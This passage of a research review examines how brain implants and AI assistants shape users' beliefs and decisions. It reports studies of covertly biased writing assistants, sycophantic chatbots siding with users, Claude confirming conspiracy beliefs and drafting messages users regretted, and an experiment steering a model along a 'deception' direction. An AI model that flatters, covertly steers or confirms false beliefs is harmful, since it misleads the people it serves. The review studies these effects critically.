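X's device went wrong without anyone intending it. Pugh and colleagues discuss brainjacking, their term for someone taking unauthorised control of a patient's stimulator. In 2018 they knew of no such attack on a DBS system. They argue that the effect on autonomy would not always be simple, because autonomy includes both forming plans and being able to carry them out.

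Pugh and colleagues describe a fictional patient, Betty, who has DBS for severe anorexia. It seems to help her eat, but she becomes reluctant to continue because she sees anorexia as part of who she is. As her condition worsens, her parents wonder whether to take control of the device. If they did, she might be better able to pursue a long life, but they would have overridden her decision about her own brain. Pugh and colleagues allow that interference could enhance some dimensions of a person's autonomy. Even so, the gain would not cancel the loss, because Betty would have more years to act but would be following a plan her parents had chosen.

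Another fictional patient, Carl, becomes hypersexual when his implant is on, so he uses it only at home. Someone else turns it on while he is in town, and he sexually harasses someone. Once it is off again, he feels much the same as before, but he trusts himself less and begins to wonder whether he can ever be responsible for his actions if somebody might have been controlling his implant.

With an assistant, the third party may be the provider, which already controls the software and does not need to break in. Erler and Müller, citing Bauer and Dubljević, warn that a company could design an adviser to favour its own interests or its partners', even against the user's ethical commitments. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, responds to a similar worry from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, that such advisers could manipulate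 users "under conditions of unequal power". Lang answers that the proposed design should rule out third-party interference if developers honour it, but users would then be relying on the companies best placed to break that condition.

Authorisation is also a poor test for assistants, because a user who accepts the terms of service may have authorised a lot without knowing it. A more useful test is Christman's question of whether the user would object if they learned how the provider had influenced the choice.

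### Simulating an AI inside the brain

Researchers cannot yet ethically test what would happen if an AI system directly read and altered a person's thoughts, so a group at the MIT Media Lab that includes Constanze Albrecht and Pat Pataranutaporn simulated it. In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a language model stands in for the human mind, and a second system, the "AI-Symbiont", reads and changes the model's internal activity.

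The project's code notes, *Simulating neural Integration*, describe a test on deception. A small version of Meta's Llama model stood in for the human. The researchers gave it opposite instructions, to be deceptive or not, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity. The result was a direction associated with deception, which they could add to the model's activity or subtract from it. The model then answered 20 scenarios, ten with deceptive roles and ten with honest ones. It answered each without interference, with a push in the direction it was already leaning, and with a push the other way. Another language model, Claude, rated every answer five times on a seven-point scale.

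Across the study, stimulation that went against the task lowered performance more than helpful stimulation raised it. The researchers suggest that the risks of misaligned stimulation may substantially exceed the benefits of aligned stimulation. That is a lot to infer from a language model. In the deception test, for example, a model playing a deceptive role might already score near the top of the scale, which would leave its score more room to fall than to rise. The model also had no illness to treat, whereas the people who benefited from DBS were seriously ill beforehand.

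The full title calls the simulation a "design provocation", which seems fair. The AI-Symbiont changes internal activity directly, so the result is more relevant to future implants that contain AI than to an assistant that sends its user a message.

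## Do assistants change what users think without their noticing?

Marek never noticed that his assistant had left out his pension. Researchers have studied this kind of influence mainly in writing tasks, because they can make an assistant favour one side of a question and compare its users with people who wrote without one.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant, without telling the participants, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

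People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45 per cent of the group with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted survey answers in its own direction by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. With a shift of that size, the average user of the favourable assistant would view social media more favourably than about 58 per cent of the people who wrote alone, instead of 50 per cent.

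Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant, and posts that took four to six minutes to write still tended to favour the assistant's view. Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Even when it contradicted their own views, only 30 per cent disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument.

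Jakesch and colleagues had not asked for people's opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but could not measure whether individuals changed their minds. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed this in two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. In the second, the researchers recorded people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks in advance. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote alone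 did not change.

This is a good replication, but not an independent one, because four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 experiment. In both papers, the assistant was far more one-sided than a commercial product is likely to be. The results therefore show that an assistant can influence people in this way, but they are weaker evidence of how strongly an ordinary email assistant does so.

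About 30 per cent of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, they may already have differed from the control group. But interviews suggest how rejected suggestions could still influence a writer. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant and then watched a replay of their session. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits, but took up the assistant's points about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful suggestions and wrote rebuttals, so the suggestions still determined the subject.

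Bhat and colleagues use the term "reactive writing" for when writers decide whether they agree with the assistant's latest suggestion instead of working out what they think. The writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete or edit the text, but they didn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. In a separate analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, topics the assistant suggested tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Writers with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner. They seem to have spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions.

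### Arguments, drafts and warnings

A change of opinion is not harmful in itself. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, some people who doubted vaccines gave up conspiracy beliefs after talking to a chatbot, and they may simply have heard a good argument. People persuaded by an argument can usually repeat it, look for its flaws and ask someone else about it. But a user who leaves a draft or a default unchanged may never consider that its content could be wrong.

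Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by having one group in their first experiment read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing alone. According to the abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, similar suggestions had more influence when they came from the writing assistant than when they appeared as static text. So new information does not fully explain the shift. People may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, or adjusted their opinions to match it, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not show which. Either would be an old psychological effect, but the assistant adds a steady supply of sentences for one side when the writer is looking for something to say.

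In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their views. Mor Naaman, who worked on both papers, calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Warnings sometimes work. In the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether a patient had a disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. A warning that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. The warning may have worked because participants had a rule to check the AI against, which people don't have for a question like the death penalty. Telling people about an assistant's particular slant may also help more than a general warning. *Framing an AI with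 Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an assistant after seeing a description of its values. But relying on it less may not be enough to prevent influence if people can move towards its view without accepting any of its words.

### Drafts that make people sound alike

An assistant can also change what other people believe its user thinks. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate a political proposal, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their view. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion.

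The writers edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 per cent of the time. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions. They also seemed richer, better educated and more cheerful.

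The writers also became harder to tell apart. Readers' ratings were significantly more alike for the AI versions on 22 of the 29 qualities they judged. This was partly because the AI made hesitant writers sound far more confident but hardly affected those who already sounded sure of themselves. A writer who is 60 per cent in favour of a policy and says so hesitantly may want to sound clearer, but removing the hesitation also removes information about what they think.

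Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, a notice that AI tends to do this did not reliably change how often people edited the drafts or preferred them. In another, instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Using software trained on readers' ratings to choose among several drafts cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of cases in which people preferred the AI version fell from about 59 to 49 per cent. The exaggerated drafts also sounded clearer and more confident, which people liked, so companies that compete for users have a reason to leave the exaggeration in.

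Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed. A writer could approve an overstated paragraph without changing their mind. The influence would then be on readers. In a further experiment, readers moved 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale after AI-assisted paragraphs than after human ones.

AI suggestions can also push people's writing toward one culture's style. A US government research archive's page for the preprint *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* also summarises an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States. AI suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

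### Advice that takes the user's side

A sycophantic assistant pulls users towards the position they already hold, whereas the assistants in the writing experiments pulled them towards one the researchers had chosen. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the 11 AI models tested sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

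They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined they had written such a post, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

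| Experiment | People | Felt more in the right (7-point scale) | Less willing to make amends (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had a view of what had happened, but they still affected behaviour. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75 per cent of those with the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those with the approving one. The researchers did not find out whether anyone sent their letter or made up with the other person.

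People rated the flattering chatbot's answers as higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back to it. They called the flattering and disapproving chatbots objective or fair about equally often. Labelling a reply as AI made people trust it less but did not make it less influential. Fortune (2026) reports a stronger claim from Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, that sycophantic answers affect people even when they recognise the sycophancy.

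Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so a one-point gap between approval and disapproval could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that included a neutral chatbot. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or see that person's side less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

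This weakens the case that flattery itself distorts people's judgment of a quarrel, but doesn't overturn it. Blaming the other person is different from feeling in the right. Cheng and colleagues had also left out a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. If an even-handed answer already sounds like agreement, comparing it with flattery will understate flattery's effect. Either way, a user who hears approval where a friend would have objected is less likely to apologise.

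Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. They did not become more certain of their views or less humble about them than the neutral group.

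In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. So users may get flattery partly because they choose it, which makes it harder to describe the influence as something a company does to them.

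### When the assistant chooses the evidence

An assistant can mislead someone by choosing what they see, even without flattery or a false statement. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

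Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up by two. If the chatbot shows 8-10-12, the guess seems more likely to be right, although the sequence fits the true rule just as well. A sequence such as 2-8-14 would have shown that the guess was wrong. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent did when the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does, about the same as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the confirming version did.

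Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person would fall into this trap. Call a possible rule *h*, the first sequence *d₀* and the chatbot's sequence *d₁*. A rational person updates by asking how likely *d₁* would be under each rule, on the assumption that it came from the real one. If the chatbot actually picked *d₁* to fit the person's guess, and each guess is as common as the first sequence makes it probable, then on average

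E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

So a large group of people would be no closer to the truth after the chatbot's help than before it. But each person who keeps getting examples that fit one guess grows steadily more confident in it. The user mistakes the examples for independent evidence and has no easy way to discover the error.

An agent that compares hotels or summarises the news also chooses its user's evidence. If Ines mentions that she likes quiet places and her assistant shows her three quiet hotels, she learns nothing about the livelier one she might have preferred. If it books one for her, she may not see any alternatives. The number puzzle shows that an assistant can narrow what people find out even if nobody designed it to, but it can't show how often this happens with real purchases or whether agents favour particular sellers.

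### How small steps could add up

The shifts in these experiments are mostly modest, but each followed only a few minutes or a few weeks of use, and someone might talk to an assistant for years. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates why that could matter.

Suppose Marek's wish to leave his job is at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and his assistant consistently leans towards 80. Each suggestion lies a fraction *b* of the way from his current view to 80, and he moves a fraction *a* of the way towards each suggestion. Every exchange then closes a fraction *ab* of the remaining gap, so that

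gap after *n* exchanges = (1 − *ab*)ⁿ × starting gap.

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the first suggestion is at 32, 12 points from Marek's view, and he moves 1.2 points towards it. No later step is bigger. After 35 exchanges about half the gap has closed, and after 100 about 87 per cent has, which puts him at 72. He might have rejected a suggestion at 72 on the first evening, but none of the suggestions he got was that far from his view at the time.

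There is some evidence that repeated exposure to a biased AI can change people's own judgments. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had people judge whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, people switched to its answer about a third of the time. Over the course of 300 such trials, they became more biased themselves.

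The evidence from conversation and writing fits the calculation less well. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant influenced people's first sentences and that its influence did not grow as they wrote. In the three-week experiment, people's greater willingness to ask the sycophantic chatbot for advice appeared early and then held steady. Some of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed grew more irritated with their assistant over time, which would make *a* shrink, while others came to trust it so much that they accepted suggestions before reading to the end. The constant *a* is therefore an assumption made for convenience, and these studies do not establish it.

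Nobody knows how long the shifts in opinion last, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured them only in the short term. The stakes were also low, since participants were mostly earning a few dollars to write about public issues. Someone deciding whether to resign may read more carefully, or may be too tired to. The experiments also don't show that an assistant is a worse influence than a newspaper or an opinionated relative, because they compared it with writing alone, a list of arguments or another chatbot.

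Other people also influence users' views in other directions. If talking to his wife after each exchange moved Marek 2 per cent of the way back towards his original view, he would settle at about 50 instead of approaching 80. This protects him only if he keeps having those conversations. The people in the three-week experiment saw their friends and families as much as before, but those who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as willing to take their problems to it as to friends and family.

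## How often do people hand personal decisions to an assistant?

In the experiments on writing and flattery, researchers arranged the encounters between people and assistants. To learn how often people ask an assistant to judge or decide for them in ordinary life, researchers need records of real conversations, and the companies that sell assistants hold most of them.

Personal advice is a small part of what people use assistants for. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In about 6 per cent of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Roughly a quarter of these requests were about health, another quarter about careers, and 12 per cent about relationships. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social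 Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of ChatGPT in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages.

Most users also seem to direct their own conversations with an assistant. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of its usage data. According to a news report on Webull, Stanford researchers found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and typically adapted Claude's answers instead of copying them word for word. But these findings cover all kinds of use, so they are a poor guide to personal decisions such as whether to leave a partner.

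### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those in which such requests might do harm. This is largely Anthropic's study of its own product, because two of the four authors worked there and Claude models did the rating.

The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user toward any of these three outcomes. Anthropic illustrates all three with someone deciding whether to quit a job, which is Marek's situation.

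Reality distortion would mean the assistant gave Marek a false idea of which other jobs would suit him. In value judgment distortion, he might start to put salary and job title ahead of things he cares about more. In action distortion, he might send a cover letter written by the assistant that stresses qualifications he has doubts about and leaves out his real reasons for applying.

Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values. An assistant that replaces a user's judgment with its own can therefore disempower them even if its judgment is good. The definition also includes accurate beliefs, so it covers someone who acts wholeheartedly on a delusion, whom a test of authenticity alone would miss.

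The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. Authority projection means treating the assistant as a superior, ranging from a mentor to a "Master" whose permission the user seeks. Attachment means a strong emotional bond with the assistant, such as a romance. Reliance and dependency means needing the assistant to get through the day. Vulnerability covers crises in the user's life, such as bereavement or abuse.

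### One week of conversations

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those in which the problem could hardly arise, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on each kind of potential and each amplifying factor, from none to severe. On the scale for action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

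| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Reality distortion potential was the most common kind at the severe level, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Action distortion is the most common kind at the moderate level but the rarest at the severe level. People apparently hand over a single important decision fairly often, but they seldom let an assistant run their lives.

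The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, though a chart in Anthropic's own summary shows a figure closer to 9.5 per cent. The rate was about 5 per cent for health and below 1 per cent for software development. The overall figures are low partly because software development made up about 40 per cent of all use.

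Of the four amplifying factors, vulnerability was the most often severe, in about one conversation in 300. Disempowerment potential was more common the more severe any factor was. About a quarter of conversations with marked dependency involved people with no working support from family, friends or professionals.

These rates depend heavily on the automatic rater. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater that called every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The rater also made some odd mistakes, such as flagging conversations for authority projection because users had ordered Claude to call them "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

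### "It wasn't me"

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They detected distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720) and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). They found no distorted value judgments that week, but a user who has adopted someone else's values may have no reason to complain.

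In the belief cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or other delusions that Claude had confirmed. Some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most continued to hold their false beliefs.

In the action cases, people sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These phrases illustrate what users said but may not be their exact words, because the researchers worked from machine-written summaries to protect privacy.

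Patient 07 said much the same about her long walk under brain stimulation, but she knew it at the time and could not stop. These users could have deleted the draft, but they recognised the problem only afterwards. Their regret is also an uncertain sign of whose message it was. People can regret a message that was true to them because it led to a quarrel, and someone who won a partner back with an assistant's words may never say that the words weren't their own.

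The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the assistant. That is plausible, but false alarms would make the figures too high. The rater had flagged 13,172 conversations for moderate or severe action distortion potential. If it wrongly marked one in a hundred of these as showing signs of actual distortion, those errors would account for about half of the 270.

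In most of the flagged conversations, users asked Claude what to say, whether they were in the wrong and what to do next, and they rarely objected to the answers. Claude was not pushing them towards a hidden goal. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. People in the flagged conversations had asked for direction, whereas users in the opinionated-assistant experiments didn't know they were being steered. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough.

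### Why users rated risky conversations highly

Sharma and colleagues rated disempowerment potential in the same way for more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it does not simply reflect a difference between personal conversations and frustrating coding sessions.

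Users were probably judging whether they had got what they wanted. Someone who asks for a script and receives a fluent one is satisfied, and someone who asks whether a partner is manipulative may be relieved to hear a firm yes. Any harm comes later. Approval fell well below average in conversations with signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. It stayed above average where there were signs that the user actually held a false belief, presumably because people do not know that a belief they hold is false.

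The researchers offer another possible explanation, that people have a robust desire to defer. We cannot tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who click thumbs up or thumbs down are also not typical of all users.

High ratings matter because developers train assistants on human preferences. A preference model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to reward an assistant during training. If people prefer to be told what to do, training could make assistants more willing to tell them.

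To test this, the researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending with a request, such as for advice on what to do next, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. They generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used a standard preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from sets of two, four or more, up to all 32. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering answers among those picked should rise if the preference model tended to score them higher than other answers, and fall if it tended to score them lower.

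The share hardly changed, so the standard preference model gave no strong push in either direction on these prompts. This is less worrying than the user ratings, but it also means training against such a model is unlikely to remove the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers sometimes labeled identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best". Such inconsistency could hide a mild preference.

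### The unexplained rise during 2025

In the same feedback data, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump.

A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the high-risk subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

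Improvements in the models could produce a similar rise. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, four are risky and 50 are complaints about failed tasks. If better models cut the complaints to 20, the same four risky conversations are now out of 70, and their share rises from 4 to nearly 6 per cent without any change in how people seek advice. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations and do not attribute the rise to any model.

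### Treating an assistant as an oracle

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, did this in a study from September that did not depend on a company's access to its own data. They call a request oracular if it asks the assistant to supply a judgment or decision on a subjective personal question. For each kind of oracle request, they describe an alternative that leaves the judgment with the user. Marek might ask either version:

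| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Is my boss trying to push me out? | What could explain how my boss is behaving? |
| Judging right and wrong | Is it selfish to leave now? | How might my colleagues and my family each see it? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I take the job? | What are my options, and what might follow from each? |
| Expressing oneself | Write a goodbye message to my team. | Make my goodbye message shorter. |

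A language model sorted about 68,000 prompts from two public collections into these categories. More than 90 per cent of requests about understanding someone or judging right and wrong were oracular, compared with about 45 per cent of requests about choosing what to do. People seem more willing to ask what to think than what to do, though the wording may exaggerate the difference, since few people would naturally ask for several interpretations of a text message.

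Fifty-two Americans then gave the researchers access to labels for some 140,000 of their own messages to ChatGPT or Claude, going back as far as December 2022. Among a given person's personal requests, the odds that a request was oracular rose by 40 per cent a year. Someone whose personal requests were half oracular at the start would reach about 58 per cent after a year. Oracular requests did not clearly grow as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing, but their number more than doubled each year as people used the assistants more.

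Before they saw the results, participants described their own habits, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they used AI in most. When an oracle role was among their three most frequent uses, participants ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the other roles. Some of the gap could be because participants understood the categories differently from the software, but nearly all of them accepted the analysis as accurate.

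Several participants were unhappy with what they learned. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they intended to rely on AI less as an oracle, although nobody has checked whether they did. The tool had labelled the two styles "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and this wording may have encouraged some of the regret. The group is also small and unusual. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 used AI enough for personal matters to qualify, and only 52 of those finished.

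### What prompts people to ask for a verdict

In another part of the study, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with a language model labelled either as AI or as human. Oracle requests made up 20 per cent of messages when the model was labelled AI and 11 per cent when it was labelled human.

People may expect more certainty from a machine, but the experiment can't establish that because the researchers had told the "human" partner to behave like a person, which made its replies different. The gap was already there in people's second message, after only one reply. This makes their expectations a more plausible cause, though that reply could still have caused the gap. Among people who knew they were talking to AI, those who described AI more warmly were also more likely to ask for a verdict.

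Cheng and colleagues also reanalysed messages from the three-week experiment with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the neutral one. People may ask for verdicts more often when a chatbot takes sides, whether it flatters or challenges them. The gap between the groups did not widen over the three weeks, so there is no sign here of a self-reinforcing habit.

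### How people use AI, and how much

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) found that how people approached AI tended to matter more than how much they used Claude. This bears on whether handing over decisions harms people in proportion to their use, since heavy users should then be worse off. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 users in March, followed up 624 of them in September, and compared their answers with their actual use. People rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships.

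The survey also scored intentionality, meaning how deliberately people used AI and how well they could control their use. According to a Chinese account of the full report, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), people with higher scores did better on all four measures. The link was strongest for self-knowledge, with a correlation of 0.36. Time spent, days active and number of conversations had no clear link with wellbeing. More than a third of people said they sometimes used AI out of habit when they did not need it.

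A correlation of 0.36 is moderate and leaves about 87 per cent of the variation in self-knowledge unexplained. It also doesn't show whether deliberate use helps people know their own minds or whether people who already do use AI more deliberately. Both scores were self-reported, and since most of Cheng and colleagues' participants misjudged how they used AI, some people who believe they use it deliberately may be mistaken.

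Only one of the four measures, the average rating for capability, changed significantly over the six months. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and the fall was about three times as large among people aged 18 to 24. A quarter of that age group said in interviews that AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 45 and over. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that people whose use of Claude had grown felt slightly more capable. The study had no comparison group of non-users, and more than two-thirds of the original sample was missing in September, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall.

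### When is it reasonable to defer?

Neither research team treats deference as a harm in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that patients defer to doctors and children to parents, and ask whether deferring leads to a false belief or an action against the person's own values. Cheng and colleagues leave open which questions people may reasonably hand over. Their categories don't account for the stakes, so asking an assistant to plan an evening and asking it whether to divorce both count as oracle requests, even though a tired person loses very little by letting software choose the film.

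Deferring makes most sense when the adviser has knowledge the user lacks and somebody has tested its answers. Rita Leggett's warning light met both conditions. Marek could similarly rely on an assistant to explain how his pension works, then check the figure with the provider himself. He has less reason to ask it whether he would miss his team, because he is better placed to know.

Quarrels are a bad subject on which to defer to an assistant, because it usually hears only one side. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found sycophancy in 9 per cent of advice conversations overall but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed about half as much sycophancy as its predecessor on relationship questions, but it still had to judge the partner from the user's account.

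It also matters whether people have other help available. Some told Claude that they turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, refusing to give a direct answer about a medicine or a debt might leave them with no help. Sharma and colleagues likewise hold that in an acute crisis, safety should come before encouraging users to decide for themselves. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants described asking AI to make decisions when under stress, then going back to working things out alone once life calmed down. That could be a sensible use of help if the person does go back.

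The people who underestimated how often they made oracle requests may have been close to the automatic deference that worried Danaher. Users who deliberately let an assistant choose have still made that decision themselves, but it is hard to say the same of users who defer out of a habit they haven't noticed.

Even a verdict can help people decide for themselves. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin tosses in which people's reactions to the result reflected what they already wanted. If the assistant told Marek to resign and he felt disappointed, he might learn that he wanted to stay. But unlike a coin, an assistant can follow its verdict with a page of good reasons, which might persuade him before he notices his disappointment.

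## Who is the author, and who is responsible, when a device or an assistant takes part?

Some of the people who told Claude "it wasn't me" had just sent someone a message Claude had drafted. They had still pressed send, and the recipient had read it. People can be responsible for something that never felt like theirs, and they can also willingly put their names to it.

### When work done with AI feels like one's own

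In everyday talk about authorship, people mix up claimed authorship, psychological ownership and the sense of agency, but an assistant can weaken any one of these without affecting the others. Claimed authorship is whose name goes on the work. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), this feeling can develop through controlling the thing, knowing it closely and putting something of oneself into it.

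In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that did not. People tended not to feel that work was their own when they had only approved it. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt ownership when they had led the work, gone back and forth over it or rewritten the result. Even a bad draft could help, because disagreeing with it showed them what they wanted.

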